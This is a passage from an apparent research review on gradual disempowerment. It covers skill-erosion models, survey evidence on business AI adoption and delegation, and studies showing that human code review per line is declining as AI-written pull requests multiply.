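The threshold is less well supported than the dependent state. In the equations, independence becomes unstable only at K = 1, and the figure of 0.85 comes from the simulation alone. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness, which they say pushes individuals across the dividing line early. The starting point also matters. The simulated individuals begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. With the paper's baseline settings and K at 0.85, the two equations have a balance point between the end states, at a capability of about 0.94 and delegation of about 9%. People who begin with less skill and more delegation than that are already on the dependent side of the line, without any random shock. More skilled people would stay independent at a higher K. The simulation also uses a setting for the share of tasks that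 AI can do, which is in neither printed equation, so the equations may not reproduce the simulated figures exactly.

Another problem with the threshold is that AI may already have crossed it in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Park and colleagues estimated K for real systems by dividing AI scores by expert human scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, and taking the average. K was 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its K to 0.83 and delay the crossing by about a year, until GPT-4o.

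So if exam scores measure the right thing, office workers have been using AI that is past the critical point for most of the period since 2023. Park and colleagues can reply that skills take time to fade, and they describe their estimates of K as upper bounds, since tests may overstate competence in real work. Both replies are reasonable, but if we accept them, the threshold gives employers no usable warning, because employers don't know when AI crossed it at work or how long the collapse should take.

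The claim about recovery contains a plain error. Park and colleagues put the recovery time from complete dependence at around 1/(αε). With α at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, this comes to 2,000 time units, which they give as the time needed to regain half of full capability after AI has gone. They conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. But 1/(αε) reflects the speed of learning at the very beginning, when people know nothing. In their own equation, learning accelerates as skill returns. Setting D to zero and integrating from H = 0 to H = 0.5 gives:

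time = ln[(0.5 + ε) ÷ 0.5ε] ÷ [α(1 + ε)] ≈ 4.6/α

At the same settings, the integral is about 92 time units, less than a twentieth of the paper's figure of 2,000. Elsewhere, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same value of ε, which is much closer to 92 than to 2,000.

People who still have some skill recover faster. Someone who has fallen to a tenth of full capability needs about 42 units of time without AI to return to half. Falling from half to a tenth under full delegation takes about 54 units at the paper's baseline rate of forgetting, so recovery is slightly faster than the loss.

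How many years this would be depends on α, which is 0.05 in the paper's simulations but 0.013 in its comparison with school test scores. If 0.013 is a yearly rate, regaining half of capability from nothing would take about 350 years, so the claim of centuries could still be defended on other grounds. But that defense assumes that an adult relearns a job only as fast as national school results change.

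Park and colleagues fit their model to evidence that covers forgetting much better than recovery. They calculated each rate of forgetting from a single reported decline, including one from a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. A formula with one adjustable number can always match one observation, and they acknowledge that these fits do not test the model. The comparison with school scores is a stricter test because it covers 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. However, it substitutes internet adoption for delegation and does not use the equation for how delegation grows. They accept that present evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

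The corrected calculation implies that people regain their skills within a moderate time once they practise again. Under the second equation, however, they keep choosing to delegate while AI remains available, because they perform worse than it does. An employer or regulator could override that choice. In the simulations at K = 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, although people would still have lost most of their skill.

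### Slow relearning and reluctant returns

Other models also produce two end states, but they differ in how people relearn. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) compared a learner who delegates a fixed share of her tasks with one who delegates more whenever AI outperforms her. With a fixed share, the learner's skill settles at the same level wherever she starts. At the model's default settings, delegating half her tasks leaves her with a third of full skill. A learner who adjusts to results ends up either fully skilled or fully reliant, depending on where she starts. Better AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to reliance and lengthens the period in which delegating looks like a good idea.

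Like Park and colleagues, Huang and Vishnoi make learning very slow for people with almost no skill. They present this as a mathematical convenience and do not claim that people learn that way. They also describe the model as qualitative, without measured values. The agreement between the two models therefore adds little evidence that skills are hard to regain.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) assumes the opposite, that workers relearn fastest when they have the most to relearn, yet finds that they can remain reliant on AI. In the model, each worker occasionally looks at a colleague and tends to copy whoever is doing better. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone has lost their skill, they return to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted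 work falls below about 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 0.49, so a smaller fall is enough to bring people back. The speed at which skills erode does not affect the threshold.

In this model, someone who has just stopped using AI has almost no skill, does poor work and attracts few imitators before she goes back to using it. A period of low prices can therefore leave a population reliant on AI after prices return to normal. Lambiotte describes lost skill as a switching cost for people who stop using AI, which grows the longer they have used it.

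Workers in the model copy their colleagues without working out what they would earn after switching. An insurer can do that calculation and pay for six months of poor work if the result is worth having. It might still decide against this if the trainees could leave for a competitor as soon as they became useful. So the model applies more easily to freelancers, students and lightly managed staff than to a firm prepared to fund retraining.

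*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) focuses on the ability to explore and solve unfamiliar problems rather than on routine skill. In its model, people with little of this ability stay that way after AI use falls back, provided that the ability is easier to rebuild the more of it they have. AI that helps people explore, instead of exploring for them, reverses this result. An insurer whose system suggests questions for a claims handler to investigate may therefore keep the ability to take the work back, even if it uses AI as much as a competitor whose system settles the claims.

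### The capability confound

The capability confound is that steadily improving AI makes delegation rise whether or not organisations could reverse it. Suppose the insurer adopts its system at $950,000 a year and the price then falls to $600,000. The insurer keeps the system whether restoring its team would cost $3m or nothing, because the team itself still costs $1m a year. A researcher who sees only that the insurer never went back therefore can't tell how hard going back would be.

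*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) gives a formal version in a result titled "Irreversibility of Automation". Once AI does a job more cheaply than a person, after allowing for risk, the work does not return as long as human costs and organisational constraints stay the same. The proof assumes negligible switching costs, so the work stays with AI only because AI remains cheaper after allowing for risk. The work could return if people became more skilled, AI became riskier or new regulation was introduced. This kind of irreversibility is therefore quite different from a ratchet, although both would produce the same rising line on a chart of AI use.

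The confound can also hide a ratchet. While the price keeps falling, the insurer has no reason to find out what a new claims team would cost, and that cost could grow from $500,000 to $3m without anybody noticing. Early reversals do not rule out a ratchet. If a firm gives up an AI system after eight months, when its former staff are still looking for work, that shows reversal is possible after eight months, but not that the same firm could reverse after five years.

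More informative evidence has to come from cases where AI's advantage shrinks or disappears, or from direct measurements of what reversal would cost.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Four kinds of observation could distinguish a ratchet from reversible diffusion.

| Observation | Reversible diffusion | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal cost by length of delegation | Levels off after the system has settled in | Keeps climbing as delegation continues |
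| Recovery after people lose the tool | Work suffers for a time, then returns to its earlier standard | Recovery is slow or stops short |
| Response when the tool gets worse or dearer | Delegation recedes, perhaps after a delay | Delegation persists, especially where it has lasted longest |
| People able to take the work back | Their number falls as the need for them falls | Their number falls below what employers want, and hiring does not fix it |

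Researchers need to know what the cost of reversal consists of, because any business system becomes harder to remove as other software comes to depend on it. If most of the insurer's $3m goes on reconnecting databases, its problem resembles replacing an old payroll system. If most of it goes on finding and training people who can judge a claim, delegation has damaged the insurer's ability to have people do the work. Researchers should also compare firms that delegated similar work at different dates, and include firms that never reversed, because those that did will tend to be the ones that could do it cheaply.

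A withdrawal episode, in which people who have been relying on an AI tool lose access to it, removes the capability confound for as long as it lasts. Outages and bans have produced some real cases. A bad first day is weak evidence, since people also work badly when their email stops. The speed of improvement over the following weeks and months is better evidence, particularly if somebody measured the same people's work before they adopted AI. It could also help to decide between the models, because people who have lost nearly all their skill would improve fastest at the beginning under Lambiotte's assumption, but would make almost no progress for a while and then speed up under Park and colleagues' assumption.

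Price rises can test for a ratchet without anyone losing the tool. If the price of the insurer's system rises to $1.2m and stays there, and each year of delegation adds $500,000 to the cost of going back, only firms that have delegated for less than three years will reverse. Without a ratchet, length of delegation should make little difference. A delay in reversing is weak evidence on its own, because firms facing uncertain prices have good reason to wait. Researchers would also need to compare firms in which the system worked about equally well, since the longest users may be those it suits best. They could run the same kind of test when a vendor replaces a good model with a worse one.

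The number of people who can do the work unaided matters outside the firm as well as inside it. One insurer can restore its claims team by hiring from competitors, but if every insurer has delegated its claims to AI, there may be nobody to hire. Lambiotte found that two populations with the same level of AI use and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on whether the skilled people are the ones who still work without AI. An average score on a skills test would not show that difference, so a survey should also record who still does the work regularly.

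Skills can disappear because nobody needs them any more, so a fall in the number of experts is not enough to show a ratchet. Unfilled vacancies and rising pay for people who can work without AI would show that employers wanted the skill and could not find it. Even then, training might replace the missing people within a few years, which would make the loss reversible.

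## How far delegation has spread and whether competition drives it

The extent of delegation depends on how many organisations use AI, how much work they give it and how many have since stopped using it. Researchers have counted users much more thoroughly than they have measured how much work AI is given or how many organisations have stopped. Even the counts of users are easy to misread, because the main American survey changed its question partway through.

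### Firms that use AI

Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until late 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the fintech company Ramp, objected that this wording missed much office work. A software company may not think of itself as producing goods, and a firm that uses AI in finance or sales may answer no. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI used "in any business function", and the share of businesses reporting AI use nearly doubled.

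| Date | What the Bureau asked about | Share of US firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | about 18% |
| January 2026 | Any business function | 17.7% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | 21.7% |

The January and July figures come from WeWork's analysis of the Census data, which appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. Much of the nearly sixfold rise from 3.7% to 21.7% comes from the new question wording, so the writer Dror Poleg plots the two wordings as separate series in *Firms using AI*. The share rose by a factor of about 2.7 in two years under the old wording, and by about a fifth in the first half of 2026 under the new one.

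AI use rose between December and May among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Use was much higher in the information sector (39.7%) and in finance and insurance (33.9%) than in retail (about 14%), but it had not changed significantly in either leading sector since December. Because large firms use AI more, the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than the share of firms that use it. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, put the share of workers at 32% around the turn of the year, when 18% of firms used AI.

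Survey estimates of AI use vary with who is asked. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure of 18% with a survey of individuals, 41% of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. A National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) study of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found that 69% used some form of AI. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026), a Japanese account of that study, adds that the executives who responded used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and that 28% never used it. Changes over time within one survey are more informative than its level, and in the Census series they look gradual.

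So far, American firms have also been fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption. About 9% told the Census Bureau at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June was in line with those plans. Around the turn of 2026 the expected share was 22%, close to the actual 21.7% in July. Adoption at about the planned pace fits ordinary diffusion, but it is little evidence against gradual disempowerment, which is also expected to happen through many small, planned steps.

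### How much work they hand over

The Census counts a wholesaler whose manager asks a chatbot to tidy up an email the same way as one whose AI agent pays its suppliers, though only the second has delegated much. Most AI-using firms seem closer to the first. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, and in the same Census supplement about two-thirds of AI-using firms said they used it only to assist with tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

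Small businesses show a similar pattern. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's training programme for small firms. AI use among them rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. A poll of small-business workers for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation measured delegation more directly. According to MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 64% of the workers who used AI did so mainly for their own productivity, such as for drafting and summarising, while 6% used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

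Large companies have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Respondents said whether their organisations were experimenting with AI agents, piloting them or "scaling" them. At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Nearly nine in ten respondents worked somewhere that used AI regularly, compared with about one in five firms in the Census survey, so McKinsey's sample leans heavily towards keen adopters. The gap between large and small organisations is probably more reliable than either percentage.

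The term "scaling" doesn't specify how much an agent does before a person steps in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has better data on this because it can classify what users ask for. Its Economic Index divides conversations into automation, where Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on the task together. Automation includes requests such as "Translate this document", as well as asking Claude to edit an email and then telling it to make the email more casual. Augmentation includes using Claude to learn something or to check one's own work.

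Delegation did not consistently increase on this measure. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that between November 2025 and February 2026, joint work became slightly more common in Claude's chat product, and automation fell sharply in traffic through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. API traffic was still far more likely than chat to consist of direct instructions, and coding work was moving from chat to the API, so the average for each channel can shift even if nobody changes how they work.

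In the same report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work back and forth with Claude and much less likely to hand it whole tasks. This conflicts with the models of lost skill discussed earlier, in which people who start relying on AI drift towards relying on it completely. But Anthropic points out that early users differ from later ones and that it does not observe people who signed up a year ago and have since left. Those who left may include people who delegated everything and were disappointed.

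The type of product seems to affect delegation more than experience does. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared its chat and office products with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the difference was because people delegated more on the same tasks there, and a gap remained when the same model did the work. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of exchange in the chat and office products, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. A firm could therefore increase delegation considerably by changing its employees' software, without anyone deciding that people should have less say.

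Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines what users still decide in such sessions, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It took about 12 for users the classifier rated as experts in the task and about five for novices, so the users best able to do the work themselves also delegated the most work per prompt.

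This resembles how a manager and a subordinate divide work, and it fits the view that people will increasingly supervise AI. The comparison is limited because the study leaves out sessions that ran with no person involved, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Its classifiers are also AI models reading transcripts, and they may overstate how much planning a user does when accepting Claude's proposed plan with one word.

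AI companies report the deepest delegation. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude produced over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks lasting a few days, with people still setting the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention.

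These companies sell the systems they are describing, and a share of code measures who wrote it, not who chose what it should do. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is much faster than anything in the Census data. If the rise holds up, it shows that delegation can deepen quickly where staff understand the tools, the work is already digital and management strongly wants it, though few wholesalers meet those conditions.

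### Firms and workers that stop

The share of firms using AI can rise even while many firms stop using it. Suppose that 177 firms in a thousand use AI in January and 217 do in July. Forty firms may have started and none stopped, or 100 may have started and 60 stopped. The published share would be the same in both cases, but in the second, about a third of January's users gave AI up within six months. Telling the cases apart requires following the same firms over time, and no statistical office appears to publish the rate at which firms abandon AI.

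When AI use falls, some people must have stopped using it, so the fall gives a minimum for how many did. Use appeared to fall in 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the Census data to put the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work at 11%, down a percentage point, with a sharp fall at firms of more than 250 people. A survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues showed a larger drop, from 46% of workers in June to 37% in September. If the two samples were comparable, at least a fifth of June's users had stopped by September. Part of that drop may be sampling error, since it seems large for three months and another tracker found daily use at work almost unchanged, at 12.1% in August 2024 and 12.6% in August 2025. Adoption had at least stalled, and it began to rise again in 2026.

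In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 88% of small businesses had tried AI and 74% used it at least occasionally. The remaining 14 points, about 16% of those that had tried it, now used it rarely or never. Some of these businesses still used it now and then, so 16% is a rough maximum for the share that had stopped completely.

Abandoned projects do not necessarily mean that a company is delegating less, because it can cancel one agent and keep ten. The most quoted figure on cancellations is a forecast by the research firm Gartner. In June 2025, as PPC Land reported, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls. Gartner also expects spending on agent software to more than quadruple between 2025 and 2027, from $86.4 billion to $376.3 billion.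 Both forecasts could come true, in which case the cancellations would not show up in the spending figures.

About 20% of respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that operating costs, including vendors' charges for each unit of text a model processes, had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Yet 60% expected their organisation to invest more in the coming year. Users of an ordinary technology also respond to costs by limiting their use while continuing to buy.

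None of this is strong evidence against a ratchet. A worker who stops asking a chatbot for first drafts is returning to a task she could always do, and a company that cancels a pilot usually still employs the people whose work the pilot was meant to take over. Gradual disempowerment and ordinary diffusion both allow for easy exits from shallow or recent delegation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The exit rate among firms that had delegated whole functions for years would be stronger evidence, but few firms have done that for long enough to be counted.

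### Whether heavier delegation pays

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put firms that keep people closely involved at a disadvantage. If that were already happening, firms that delegate more to AI should have some advantage over their rivals, but the surveys of company finances show little sign of one.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) to AI, about the same as in 2025. Over the same year, the share scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. The share of what they call high performers, who attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and describe its value as significant, stayed at about 6%. @IT, the NBER study, reports that 89% of its firms saw no effect on productivity over the three years to 2025, and that the average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%.

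Flat profits do not rule out competitive pressure, however. If every wholesaler in a region cuts its costs with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving none of them richer. A wholesaler that refused to use AI would still lose business. The evidence on firms that hold back is more suggestive. PYMNTS found that 21% of small businesses that rarely or never used AI lost revenue in 2025, against about 9% of frequent users. Revenue grew at 37% of the first group and 68% of the second. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found smaller gaps in the same direction. In Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), AI users were at least seven points more likely to report growth in sales and profit.

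Neither survey shows that AI caused the growth, as PYMNTS states. Growth may instead lead firms to adopt AI, since a firm with rising sales has money for software and more work than its staff can handle, while a failing shop may lack the cash or patience. There is also some demand for human work. In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of small businesses had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the job, and 14% were being paid to fix what AI had produced.

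Cutting staff does not reliably lead to higher returns. Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were piloting or using agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same among companies with high returns on the technology as among those with modest or negative returns.

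Some press accounts overstated this result. IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* reported that the companies with the deepest cuts generally did not outperform the rest. Gartner's release compares how many companies made cuts and gives no figures on how deep the cuts were, so a company that let twenty people go counts the same as one that dismissed a third of its staff. About four companies in five made cuts, which also leaves few companies for comparison. The survey shows that layoffs were common whether or not the automation was worth its cost, but it cannot establish that companies gained nothing by delegating more work and delegating it well.

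### The human step that holds output back

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives a reason why large gains on a task can add so little to results. The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined its public records with Microsoft's internal data to find out when each developer first used an AI tool. They then matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. They could not safely use non-adopters from the same year, since many were probably using AI privately.

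The study distinguished three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own and return the result. Commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by about 40% with autocomplete. The total increase was about 140% when programmers also used interactive agents, and 180% when they added autonomous agents.

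The gains were smaller on measures closer to the finished product. Developers using all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and releases, meaning versions ready for users, rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four large online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. There were more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The study includes little evidence on software that companies build for their own use, and it judges quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

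Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate how easily AI output can substitute for that work, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero would mean that AI output and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to that. In a simplified version of one stage, with both inputs given equal weight, the output Q is:

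Q = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the AI-written material that arrives at the stage and H is the human work done on it. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If A and H both start at 1, Q is 1. Tripling A alone raises Q to about 1.24, and even an unlimited supply of AI-written material raises it only to 1.26, because the reviewers cannot get through any more.

This helps to explain why heavy delegation has not yet given firms much of an edge. A software company that triples its code without adding reviewers gets about a quarter more output from this stage, and its rivals can buy the same tools. Once AI-written material is plentiful, Q rises in proportion to H, so doubling the capacity of the human stage doubles the output. A company can double that capacity by hiring reviewers, giving them better tools, or having each reviewer spend half as long on each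 item, and these are all equivalent in the model. Demirer told MIT Sloan that firms should look at where people spend too much of their time and see how AI can resolve that. This is sensible advice, and it will lead many of them to human review.

Oversight is part of the reason delegation has brought only small gains so far, which gives firms a financial reason to cut back on checking. This incentive is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than the flat profit figures are. Showing whether firms have acted on it would require evidence of how much they check delegated work.

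Testing the prediction about competition requires comparing firms with strict and light review in the same industry, and no published survey appears to do this. The closest evidence is from McKinsey's survey, in which high performers were more likely than other respondents to have determined how and when a person needs to validate a model's output. This counts slightly against the idea that oversight is a handicap, although such rules can also allow some output to go unchecked. The high-performing group had only 92 respondents, who assessed their own success.

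### Delegating without proof of profit

Companies can feel pressure to delegate to AI long before it makes them money. Profit selects for delegation when firms that delegate earn more and grow while the others shrink. Firms may also copy one another, or delegate because investors expect it or managers order it. These causes would fade under different conditions. Selection by profit continues for as long as AI is cheaper, but executives who delegate because other firms do may stop when those firms stop.

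The evidence that investor expectations drive layoffs is mostly testimony. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who presented the survey of 350 executives, said that "many CEOs turn to layoffs to demonstrate quick AI returns" and thought they were mistaken. Fortune (2026) reported that companies had cut jobs regardless of whether the technology was generating returns. Layoffs made to impress shareholders weaken human labor as an alternative to AI, just as reducing investment in workers in anticipation of AI does.

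Orders from management are better documented. In a separate Gartner (2026) survey of 321 heads of customer service in autumn 2025, four in five reported pressure over their workforce, and 31% had made or were planning layoffs of frontline staff in response to AI by early 2027. At some companies in McKinsey's survey, employees' use of AI counts in their performance reviews, so declining to delegate could hurt their careers even where the tool doesn't help. Adoption works differently at smaller firms. In the poll reported by MH&L, 19% of workers said that employees exploring tools on their own had mostly driven adoption, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation.

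Imitation is the hardest motive to establish because nobody has to admit to it. In McKinsey's survey, more respondents expected their organisation to increase its spending on AI than reported any effect on profit. This is equally consistent with imitation and with a reasonable bet on future returns.

Anthropic's written safety policy now takes competitors into account. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it promises to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

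This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues expect of costly restrictions, and it comes from a company that had made caution part of its identity. But the policy governs how Anthropic develops models, not how an ordinary employer divides work between staff and software. It is also a statement of intent, and Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Competition to build the best model is also unusually fierce. A wholesaler that keeps its clerk and waits a year to buy an agent can still buy one, probably a better one.

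The evidence up to 2026 supports management pressure as a driver of delegation more than it supports selection by profit. This weakens the case for one of the four pressures in Kulveit and colleagues' account but leaves the others in place. Anticipatory disinvestment, for example, depends only on what people expect AI to do. Raymond Douglas's complaint that readers reduce the argument to competition therefore seems fair.

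### Returns that arrive late

A defender of the competition argument can reply that it is too early to look for profits, since new technologies often cost money for years before they make any. Demirer and colleagues cite Robert Solow's 1987 remark contrasting rapid investment in computers with sluggish productivity statistics, and Narayanan gives factory electrification as a similar example. McKinsey's consultants explain the present gap in much the same way. Four in five of their respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only a quarter of those outside the high-performing group had fundamentally redesigned any workflows around it. The consultants think the limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb.

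The executives in the NBER study also expect more from AI over the next three years than they got from it over the last three. Their average forecast, according to @IT, is a 1.4% gain in productivity by 2028, although 60% of the firms still expected no effect. Such forecasts have a poor record so far. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later, 14% reported that it had, and 39% expected a reduction in the following year. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who responded does not explain it. Firms seem much better at predicting whether they will use AI than how it will affect them.

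The reply is reasonable, but if the returns are still to come, then profits did not drive the delegation of 2023 to 2026, and the claim that competition punishes careful firms remains a forecast. The reply can also be tested, because if it is right, firms that have rebuilt their work around AI should pull ahead first, and the number reporting large gains should grow. Among McKinsey's high performers, the share that had fundamentally redesigned workflows rose from 55% to nearly three-quarters in a year, but the group itself remained at about 6% of respondents.

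## Whether people still check the work

If human review limits how much a firm gets out of AI, the firm has a reason to review less. Software is the best place to find out whether firms do. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges it into the product. GitHub and similar sites record who approved each pull request, when, and what they wrote, but these records show much less about how carefully anyone read the code.

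### More code than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly met its target. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

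The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each person had about twice as many to review. The company handled most of the excess by adding automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
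| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the decline was in the share of pull requests that people reviewed with comments. Reviewers did not do less work. Assuming the data on shares and volume start from the same months, the number of pull requests that got a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

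Reviewers did not treat AI's work more leniently than other work. After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI's drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Checking became less thorough overall because there was much more work to check.

The company's records show no damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before undoing it, and that is less likely if fewer people read the code.

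To return to commenting on 39% of pull requests at the new volume, people would have to comment on nearly twice as many as they do now. This resembles a ratchet, because delegation has made human review harder to restore even if nobody has lost any skill. The company could also restore it by merging less code, but that would reduce its output.

The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, but reviewers elsewhere are also giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024. But human comments per thousand lines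 fell to 46% of their 2024 rate on those pull requests and to 36% on pull requests with visible AI use.

Regular contributors were submitting 183% more code at the median, so reviewers could have written more comments in total and still left fewer per line. The group without visible AI use probably includes some AI-written code too, because the researchers could detect only AI use that left a trace. Even so, an auditor counting formal reviews would have seen no change in that group, although comments per line had fallen by more than half.

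### Reviewers who approve more with experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether individual reviewers become more lenient as they get used to AI-written code. They used public records of pull requests that coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted to open-source projects over about seven months in 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They then divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into ten equal groups, or deciles.

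Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The rise was uneven, with 33.3% approved in the fifth tenth and 32.6% in the seventh. Formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and in the remaining reviews people commented without approving or requesting changes. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Just over half of the reviewers approved a larger share in the later half, 28% approved a smaller share and 20% did not change.

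Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues rather than slower reading.

To find out whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' work was about ten percentage points higher. The gap looked wider in July, but there were only 207 reviews of human-written code that month. The comparison covers the whole pool of reviewers because only 26 had reviewed enough of the agents' work in both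 periods to measure how each person's approval rate changed.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, approved work to clear a backlog, or become habituated and stopped looking closely after many harmless approvals. The researchers favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

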